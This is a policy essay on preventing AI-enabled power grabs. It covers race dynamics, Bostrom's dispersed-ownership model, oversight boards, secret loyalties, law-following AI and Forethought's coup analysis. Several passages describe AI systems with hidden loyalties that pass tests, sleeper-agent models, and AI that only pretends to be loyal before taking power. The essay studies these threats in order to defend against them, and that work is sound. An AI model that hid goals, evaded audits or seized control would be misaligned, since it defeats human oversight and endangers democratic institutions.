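In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against a race to build artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. They accept two assumptions that advocates of a race need. One is that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. The other is that governments know this and act mainly to survive. On these assumptions, they argue, a race could provoke a rival to attack before the system was finished, and would make the developer more likely to lose control of it. Even if the United States won the race and avoided both dangers, its democracy might not survive.

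They model the choice between racing and holding back as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint if it expects the other to hold back too. In their illustration, both states get 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. A state that races alone gets 2, and the other gets 0. (Their table appears to print the last two figures the wrong way round.) If *p* is the chance that the rival races, holding back is worth 10(1 − *p*) and racing is worth 2(1 − *p*) + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is below 8/9.

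The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much the decision would depend on the president's estimate of China's intentions. An official who could raise that estimate from 80 to 95 per cent would reverse the decision. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep intelligence analysts apart from the engineers for a similar reason, since people building AGI might exaggerate foreign progress to justify going faster.

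Katzke and Futerman argue that if a system gives the United States a decisive advantage over other states, the few people who control it will also have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country. They add that a race makes this worse, because the project must work fast and in secret, without public input.

A weapon that gives a government an advantage over foreign rivals does not always give it more power at home. The atomic bomb, for example, is useless in domestic politics. Even with superintelligence, the domestic effect would depend on the source of the military advantage. A system that could locate every enemy submarine would threaten a rival's nuclear deterrent but give the government almost no power over judges. A system that could break into a foreign army's networks could probably also break into an opposition party's.

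The army could already overpower Congress and the courts for a president if its soldiers were willing. Superintelligence would remove this dependence on soldiers only if it could do their work and would obey orders they would reject. Katzke and Futerman seem to recognise this, because they want such a system to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, as soldiers should when they refuse illegal orders. It also matters how many people control the system, since no agency would have the advantage alone if three had to approve each use.

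The inference therefore holds for a system that has general abilities, obeys its operators and answers to very few people. Speed and secrecy make these conditions more likely, so the inference is a serious objection to a rushed project. It applies equally to a private company that won the race. The domestic danger doesn't require a decisive military advantage, because AI that poses no threat to foreign militaries can still help a president bypass reluctant officials. Such an advantage may also never arise. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a possible outcome in which practical bottlenecks slow progress, competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope.

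### Bostrom's company with many owners

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would keep AGI in private hands but spread the ownership. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes one or more companies that almost anyone in the world could invest in, including the governments of rival countries, perhaps with a limit of 20 per cent for any one country. The shareholders would choose the directors. The US government could still ban an unsafe product, vet staff or stop the development of a more advanced model. It would promise not to nationalise the company, impose a special punitive tax on it or force foreigners to sell their shares.

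Bostrom thinks this arrangement creates a kind of "dual veto", because both the company and the government would hold real power. Wealthy and influential Americans would also own shares, which would give them a personal reason to resist a takeover. He argues the arrangement would be fairer to the world than an American project, which would exclude 95.8 per cent of humanity, though he concedes people in poor countries would have very little influence.

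Control can be concentrated even when ownership is dispersed. Bostrom suggests several classes of share, with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. Suppose the public owned a billion one-vote shares and the founders owned two million 1,000-vote shares. The founders would be entitled to about 0.2 per cent of the profits but would have two-thirds of the votes. A president who won them over could ignore the other shareholders.

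The promise not to nationalise is also hard to guarantee, since one Congress cannot stop a later one from repealing its laws. Bostrom suggests physical safeguards, such as placing data centres and copies of the weights in several countries. Foreign governments could also hold cryptographic keys, and the American data centres would run only while enough of those governments sent regular signals. If nine countries held keys and the data centres needed six signals, any four countries could shut them down by withholding theirs.

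An American government would find that hard to accept. Memorandum 11 requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system they depend on. The Pentagon would therefore want its own copy of the model on its own network, where the foreign keys would have no effect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper, recommends the milder measures of spreading data centres across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties.

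### A president demands exclusive access

Suppose a government project trained a model far better than any other at breaking into computer networks, and the president then restricted its use to one military command. Civilian agencies, outside testers and the project's own safety researchers would lose access, giving the command an advantage that someone could use in a coup.

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rules, the board would first have to decide whether it had a vote. Connecting the model to military networks would expand its access, so the board could demand a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the new use was safe enough. It could refuse on the grounds that, without the safety researchers, nobody would notice if the model began to behave dangerously. The board could not object that the order gave the president too much power, because Hastings-Woodhouse leaves questions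 about strategic use to others.

The engineers could not pause a model that had already finished training. An engineer could object anonymously through a representative, and a panel of three would hear the case, but the command might be using the model in the meantime. The inspector general could investigate, but if the project belonged to the Pentagon, the secretary of war could block an investigation that touched on sensitive operations. The inspector general would then have to inform Congress within 30 days. Congress could hold hearings or cut the project's funding in the next budget.

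If the board refused and the president went ahead, he would be defying a statute, which would put him in the category where Jackson considered presidential power weakest. Someone would still need standing to sue. A private company that lost access might have it, but a civilian agency could hardly sue the president.

| Model | Who appoints the head | Who has access | Who can stop it | What happens to the order |
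|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project run by the executive | The president | Whoever the head allows | The president, or Congress by law or budget | The head obeys or loses the job |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's project | Probably the president; the Senate confirms the board | Staff, the board and approved users | Engineers briefly, the board, the president | The board can object on safety grounds only |
| Allied partnership | The members, under their agreement | The members, under their agreement | The United States as host; allies can withdraw money | Allies protest, but cannot reach computers in America |
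| Bostrom's company | Directors whom shareholders elect | Customers | Directors, regulators, perhaps foreign key-holders | The directors agree, or the dispute goes to court |
| Several companies | Each company's own board | Customers of each | Each company for its own model, and regulators | The president must persuade or compel each one |

In Bostrom's model, the president could offer the company a lucrative contract, and the directors might accept it the same day. If they refused, he could use the Defense Production Act to make the company put the command's orders ahead of other customers'. To shut those customers out, he would need the act's more doubtful allocation power or some other statute. The company would lose sales, so it could sue, and its foreign shareholders would probably complain to their governments. But if the command already had a copy of the weights, it could keep using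 the model during the lawsuit.

If several companies were developing frontier AI, the president could buy exclusive use of one company's model, but the advantage would last only until a competitor released one as good. Keeping it would require exclusive deals with every leading developer. Any one of them could prevent this by refusing, as long as it could still sell its model to everyone else.

Congress could strengthen Hastings-Woodhouse's design by also requiring the board to approve any change to the list of people and agencies that may use a model. The board would then judge who should hold power as well as whether the system was safe. Its members would need both political judgement and technical skill, and a president would have a stronger reason to fill the board with friends.

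## AI-enabled coups: seizing power without the cooperation of soldiers and officials

A coup is an unlawful seizure of state power by a small group, and a self-coup is an unlawful seizure of further power by a leader already in office. Until now, anyone attempting either has needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep working. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could do the work of these soldiers and officials, so that a small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy.

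The April 2025 paper "AI-Enabled Coups" is about AI that outperforms the best human experts at strategy, weapons development and breaking into computers, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. It describes the systems that existed at the time as too limited to help much with a coup. The paper relies on the history of coups, a few laboratory demonstrations and invented scenarios, which are better evidence of how such a coup could happen than of how likely it is.

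### Three risk factors

The most visible danger is AI that openly obeys one office-holder. Forethought describes a scenario in which an army buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots obey him, since he is commander-in-chief. Engineers therefore train them to obey both the law and him, but nobody decides which comes first when the two conflict. In some situations, the robots will then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers might have refused.

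A military commander could try to make the AI systems in his command equally obedient to him, but the president and the other services would have good reason to object. A company leader can get such obedience more easily, though only inside his firm. In Forethought's example, a developer replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions too, and managers reply that this would slow the work. The system gives the leader more power over the company, but soldiers and officials still have no duty to obey him.

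Secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions built into an AI system to serve a particular person or group, could get around that limit. The system would behave normally in tests and in daily use. Forethought considers the leaders of AI developers the most likely source, because their organisations build the models. If AI did most of a company's research, its leader could tell the research systems to make the next model loyal to him, and that model could pass the loyalty on to its successors. The armed forces might eventually install one of these models without any human except the leader knowing about its loyalty.

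A president or general would need help from a developer, or from engineers in a government project, to plant a secret loyalty in an AI system. In 2025 a company leader would have needed help too. Researchers had already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them, but Forethought believed it would be very difficult to turn a prominent model into one unnoticed because it took so much technical work. The need for engineers' help becomes a weaker safeguard as AI replaces them.

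Someone could also gain power by keeping the most capable AI to themselves. Company executives can use new models months before their customers can, and a president or commander can demand exclusive use on grounds of national security. Such a restriction may be justified, since a model that could help terrorists build weapons should not be public. But each restriction leaves fewer people with tools as good as those of the person in charge. A leader who alone has superhuman legal and political advice might find ways around constitutional limits before anyone else notices them.

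| | Head of state | Military commander | Company leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | Can claim it as commander-in-chief | Can claim it only within his command | Can demand it inside the company |
| Secret loyalty | Needs engineers' help | Needs engineers' help | Directs the people and systems that build the model |
| Exclusive access | Can restrict a model on security grounds | May hold clearances that few others have | Gets new models first |
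| Main obstacle | Congress, courts and people who refuse | The president and other commanders | No lawful authority over the armed forces |
| Who might notice | Inspectors general, committees, the press | Superiors, inspectors general | The board, employees, any outside auditors |

A company leader has fewer outsiders watching him than a president does. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that a developer could use its best models only internally and build up power that threatens democratic institutions before anyone outside notices. They wrote that rules for such internal use appeared to be absent, but they examined more than 20 American and European laws and proposals and found that "deploy" could usually be read to cover a company's own use of a model. Regulators may therefore have more authority than they have used, and may not have to rely on the voluntary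 White House Accord.

In another of Forethought's scenarios, the would-be ruler directs a government project that brings all advanced AI development into one organisation. The state gives him broad authority, and he replaces the researchers with AI that answers only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, so he has every later system made secretly loyal to himself. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director turns the army's robots against him. A president who centralises AI to strengthen his position could therefore face the guardianship dilemma, with the director in place of the general.

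### What changes when AI replaces people

A simple calculation with invented figures shows why the number of people matters. Suppose an illegal plan needs 100 people to comply, and each has a 2 per cent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all 100 comply is about 13 per cent, so the chance of at least one refusal is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87 per cent.

If AI does the work of 90 of these people, only 10 must comply, and the chance of at least one refusal falls to about 18 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁰), even though those 10 are no more willing to break the law than before.

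The AI systems might refuse too, but 100 copies of one model are unlikely to behave like 100 independent people. If they all receive the same order and the same facts, they will probably respond alike. In the extreme case, there is a 2 per cent chance that every copy refuses and a 98 per cent chance that none does. The average number of refusals is still two, but the plotter's risk of meeting any refusal is 2 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for 100 independent people. For real copies, the risk would be somewhere in between, because they would receive different information and their answers vary somewhat at random.

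A plotter may also be able to find out in advance whether a model would help. Sounding out a colonel risks exposure because the colonel can warn others, but a general with private access to the model can test it without that risk unless someone else can read its logs.

### Why one refusal may not stop a coup

A coup can succeed even if an officer refuses to take part, so an 87 per cent chance of a refusal does not mean the coup is equally likely to fail. Plotters can replace or arrest a colonel who refuses. His refusal does more damage if it changes what other officers expect to happen.

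In *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each officer tries to join the side he expects the others to join. He rejects the idea that it is a battle, which the stronger side wins, or a kind of election, in which officers back the side they agree with. Singh compiled data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that people on the ground can hardly tell whether a coup will succeed, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous.

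In another invented example, an officer prefers the elected government. Being on the winning side is worth 10 to him if the government survives and 8 if the coup succeeds. Being on the losing side is worth 0. If he thinks the coup has a chance *p* of success, joining it is worth 8*p* and staying loyal is worth 10(1 − *p*). He therefore joins once *p* exceeds 10/18, or about 56 per cent, although he would rather the coup failed. If many officers think this way, a believable announcement that the coup has already succeeded can make it succeed.

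*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reviews Singh's evidence. Most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana told him that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. Coups led by senior generals succeed more often, partly because generals can better convince others that the outcome is settled. In Moscow in 1991, the plotters had more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but his supporters persuaded people that soldiers were deserting the coup. The plotters lost confidence and called off their attack on the parliament.

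In Singh's account, a refusal has the most effect when it is early and public. A colonel who announces that his brigade will defend the legislature may lead other commanders to do the same, while a quiet resignation changes few people's expectations.

Orbach accepts Singh's general theory but thinks Singh underrates ideology and civilians. In the attempted coup of July 1944, German officers began to desert the plot after they heard that Hitler was alive, because everyone knew how strongly ordinary soldiers admired him. A rebellion by junior Japanese officers in 1936 collapsed after the emperor ordered the army to suppress it. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters seized a major television station, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach also notes that seven of Singh's eight detailed case studies come from Ghana.

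These cases suggest that beliefs about who has the right to rule affect what officers expect of one another. Forethought similarly argues that coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

AI could change those expectations before robots were able to defeat an army. If officers knew the capital was guarded by machines that obeyed the president, more of them would expect a self-coup to succeed, and fewer would resist it. Forethought also describes a scenario in which most officers take advice from the same AI system. Whoever controlled that system could use it to tell them all at once that a coup had the army's support. Plotters once used radio stations for this, but officers might trust their AI adviser more than a broadcast. Past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other units stayed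 out, so an AI force would not need to match the whole army.

### Did 20 people do the work of 2,000?

People often cite Project Maven as evidence that AI can already replace military staff on a large scale. The usual claim, that 20 soldiers using it matched the work of 2,000, comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study from a Georgetown University research centre.

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to analyse drone video. The army's 18th Airborne Corps later developed a version called the Maven Smart System. It gathers images from satellites and other sensors, marks possible targets for analysts, and passes requests to strike them up the chain of command. Probasco writes that the corps used it to match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in Operation Iraqi Freedom, the American campaign that began in 2003. The corps's targeting cell had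 roughly 20 people, while the earlier one "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

The source therefore supports the figures, but its account of the comparison does not explain how performance was measured or what work the 2,000 did. Probasco's team mainly interviewed people involved in the project and watched one development exercise. The corps refined the system in exercises that ended with live fire at practice targets, whereas the Iraq cell worked in a war. The 20 people are only the targeting cell. Other soldiers still fired the weapons, and at least 21 companies helped develop the software. In one set of reported tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts.

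The comparison suggests that software far short of superhuman AI can greatly reduce the staff needed to find and process targets. In the illustration above, going from 2,000 people to 20 would cut the chance of at least one refusal from almost 100 per cent to 33 per cent. But many of the 2,000 may have handled only a fragment of the information and known too little about a strike to object to it. The comparison is also not evidence that a commander could attack without human cooperation, because people chose the targets, approved the strikes and fired the weapons.

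The army's leaders next hope that firing units using the system will make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. This could do more to weaken human judgement. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per target, which leaves little time to ask whether a strike is lawful.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

If AI takes over the work of people who might refuse orders, engineers could try to build refusal into the AI. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that the law require this of AI agents, systems that carry out computer-based work with some independence, in high-stakes settings such as government. A law-following agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. O'Keefe and colleagues call the alternative an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only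 when breaking it might get its boss into trouble.

They illustrate the difference with a prison. A warden punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note that stops the prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden under a federal civil rights statute. If an AI system runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner may have nobody to sue, because the statute applies only to a "person", the state may have immunity, and the medical staff did not know the note was false.

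Few participants disputed that liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters officials, according to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026). O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want agencies to verify that an agent follows the law before giving it a sensitive job. Courts could also set aside regulations written by an AI henchman, and Congress could require agencies to run their agents only on chips that block uncertified agents.

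The harder problem is who decides what is lawful. Suppose a president, three days after losing an election, orders AI-controlled military vehicles to seal off a building where officials are counting disputed ballots. He says rioters are about to attack it and cites the Insurrection Act. Justice Department lawyers have written that the order is lawful. His opponents say he is trying to stop the count.

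| How the system decides what is lawful | What it probably does | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|
| It accepts the executive's legal opinion | Obeys | The president |
| It predicts how a court would rule | May obey, since judges rarely question a claimed emergency | Judges, if such cases reach them |
| It reaches its own view of the law | Could do either | Whoever trained it |
| It predicts the view of a special committee | Depends on the members | The committee |
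| It waits for a second authority to confirm the order | Waits | That authority |

O'Keefe and colleagues find it attractive to have an AI agent predict how courts would rule, because courts already settle legal disputes. They would forbid the agent to count on bribing a judge, hiding evidence or getting a pardon. But some rules that bind the executive are unlikely ever to reach a court, which leaves the agent with little to predict. An agent that relied on its own judgement of the law might reach eccentric conclusions and act on them.

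Having AI defer to one interpreter of the law also concentrates power. If a single trial judge could change how every government agent interpreted the law, that judge's mistakes would spread through the whole government at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving disputes over interpretation to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country. Forethought worries that a committee with this power could stage a coup. Today an army would be unlikely to support a supreme court that baselessly claimed the powers of the president and the legislature, but AI trained to defer completely to the court might.

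A president could object that the Constitution lets him interpret the law for the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require AI agents that sometimes reject his interpretation. If Congress passed such a law, a president who ordered engineers to stop the agents from rejecting his interpretation would be acting against a statute, the situation in which Justice Jackson considered presidential power weakest. The president would probably cite the Slaughter ruling and argue that his power to supervise the executive branch extends to its software.

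For the ballot order, waiting for confirmation seems the best of these choices. The delay would do harm if the rioters exist, but the president could send human police or soldiers in the meantime. Forethought tentatively suggests a simpler rule, under which fully autonomous weapons could never fire on citizens at home and only human soldiers could deal with an insurrection. The machine would then not have to resolve many of the hardest legal questions, and the president would still depend on people who can refuse.

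Whether a machine's refusal would undermine civilian control depends on what it refuses and who set its limits. A machine that refused a lawful order could do more damage than an officer who refused one, because all its copies might stop at once. One mistaken legal conclusion could ground a whole fleet of drones during a battle. If the limits came from a developer's own policy, the government could object, as it did to Anthropic's policy.

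Congress shares civilian control of the armed forces with the president, and an AI system that refuses to break an act of Congress protects Congress's part in that control. Under military law, soldiers must refuse only patently illegal orders, and an AI system could apply the same cautious standard. An order to arrest legislators to prevent a vote would probably be patently illegal. Many steps towards a self-coup, such as dismissing an official or declaring an emergency, would not be. Forethought notes that even planting a secret loyalty in an AI system may not be illegal, so a law-following system might help to plant one unless a separate rule forbade it.

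An AI system that refuses an order should only stop and report it. If the system used force to prevent a crime, it would be acting on its own view of the law. Forethought wants AI systems to alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. Such an alert would protect Congress only if it reached someone outside the president's control.

### Objections to the coup scenario

Armies often adopt technology slowly, and they have particular reason to be careful with machines that replace soldiers. Forethought replies that a war or competition between states could rush them. Maven's history gives some support to both views. The deputy defence secretary approved it in April 2017, and the team was using AI by the end of that year, according to Lawfare. But this was software for analysing video, and seven years later Probasco still considered the long-term prospects of the corps's version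 unclear. Replacing infantry would also require many capable robots. Agencies can automate office work much sooner, so AI may help a president to watch and prosecute opponents long before it can replace his soldiers.

Rival AI systems might expose a plot if several developers had models of similar strength. Forethought expects fewer leading developers in future, because training costs are rising and a company whose AI speeds up its own research could pull ahead. The market had not shrunk that far by May 2026, when the Pentagon had agreements with eight suppliers for its classified systems. But a rival's model can find a secret loyalty only if someone is allowed to use it to examine the suspect system, so eight suppliers that never see one another's work would give the Pentagon a choice of models without providing much oversight of the Pentagon.

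Unreliable AI should also discourage a careful plotter, who may get only one attempt. According to the workshop proceedings, developers do not know how to make a system that reliably does what its user intends. However, a plotter may overestimate his AI and try anyway, and a failed coup can still kill many people. Unreliability also weakens the safeguards, because a model designed to refuse to help with a coup may sometimes help anyway.

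Some people worry more about AI systems seizing power for themselves than about humans using AI to seize it. Forethought thinks a human coup could lead to an AI takeover. A plotter might seize power with AI that only pretended to be loyal and later took power from him. By then he would have pushed aside the legislators, judges and officers who could have resisted it. Audits for hidden goals would help against both dangers, but some other remedies for one could worsen the other. A single, heavily guarded project might make it harder for a dangerous system to escape, but it would also give the project's leaders the exclusive access that makes a coup easier.

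### Multiple suppliers, audits and shared access

Forethought wants armed forces to buy AI from several independent developers, so that no single secret loyalty can affect every weapon. If, for illustration, each developer had a 5 per cent chance of supplying a secretly disloyal system, an army with one supplier would face a 5 per cent chance that all its systems were disloyal. With three independent suppliers, the chance that at least one was disloyal would rise to 14 per cent, but the chance that two or more were would be below 1 per cent. Using several suppliers therefore makes some disloyalty more likely but widespread disloyalty much less likely. This helps only if loyal systems or human units can intervene against the disloyal ones.

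The suppliers must also be independent in practice. If three manufacturers all used the same company's AI to design their drones, that company could compromise all three. Forethought would therefore require AI from several developers to be used in designing weapons as well as operating them.

An audit for secret loyalties would check whether a model has hidden goals. Ordinary tests may not be enough, because a secretly loyal model would try to pass them. Forethought wants independent auditors to see the model's internal workings, its training data, its training code and the record of changes to that code. Developers would divide the work among separate teams and have several people review each change. They would also store a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several places, so that anyone could check whether the weights had since changed. This check would not detect a loyalty planted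 during training.

Audits work less well when the developer's AI is far better than the auditor's. An audit at purchase may also come too late if an earlier model inside the company was disloyal and helped to build the one on sale. Auditors would therefore need to examine models that a company uses only internally. Stix and colleagues propose that each developer have a board and a separate team to supervise such use. Those bodies would restrain a company's leader only if the leader could not dismiss their members or withhold information from them.

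Shared access would let other people use AI as capable as the leader's. Forethought proposes making most planning and strategy tools public. Closely monitored defenders of important computer systems would get the strongest hacking tools first, and employees and auditors would get the strongest AI research tools. Military tools would stay secret, but several government bodies would oversee them. Where the public cannot have a capability, legislators from all the main parties might still get the same access as the president. Each additional user adds to the risk that someone leaks or misuses a dangerous model, but Forethought considers access by only one person or small group the worst arrangement for preventing a coup.

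A determined leader could remove many of these protections. Forethought argues that many leaders would seize power only if it were easy, so even removable safeguards could prevent some attempts. It also hoped that contracts would be hard to weaken, because a government cannot change their terms without the supplier's agreement. The Pentagon's replacement of Anthropic makes this less convincing, since a government can switch suppliers instead. A statute that bound every supplier would be harder to avoid.

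Forethought would also divide command of autonomous weapons, so that nobody could direct enough of them to stage a coup. Junior officers could each control a small group, which would force a general to work through human subordinates. Alternatively, any order to a large group could require approval from several people. In the earlier illustration, 10 approvers each had a 2 per cent chance of refusing an illegal order, so the chance of at least one refusal was only 18 per cent. If the approvers came from different institutions and each had a 20 per cent chance of refusing, the figure would be 89 per cent. The law would therefore need to keep the president from choosing all 10.
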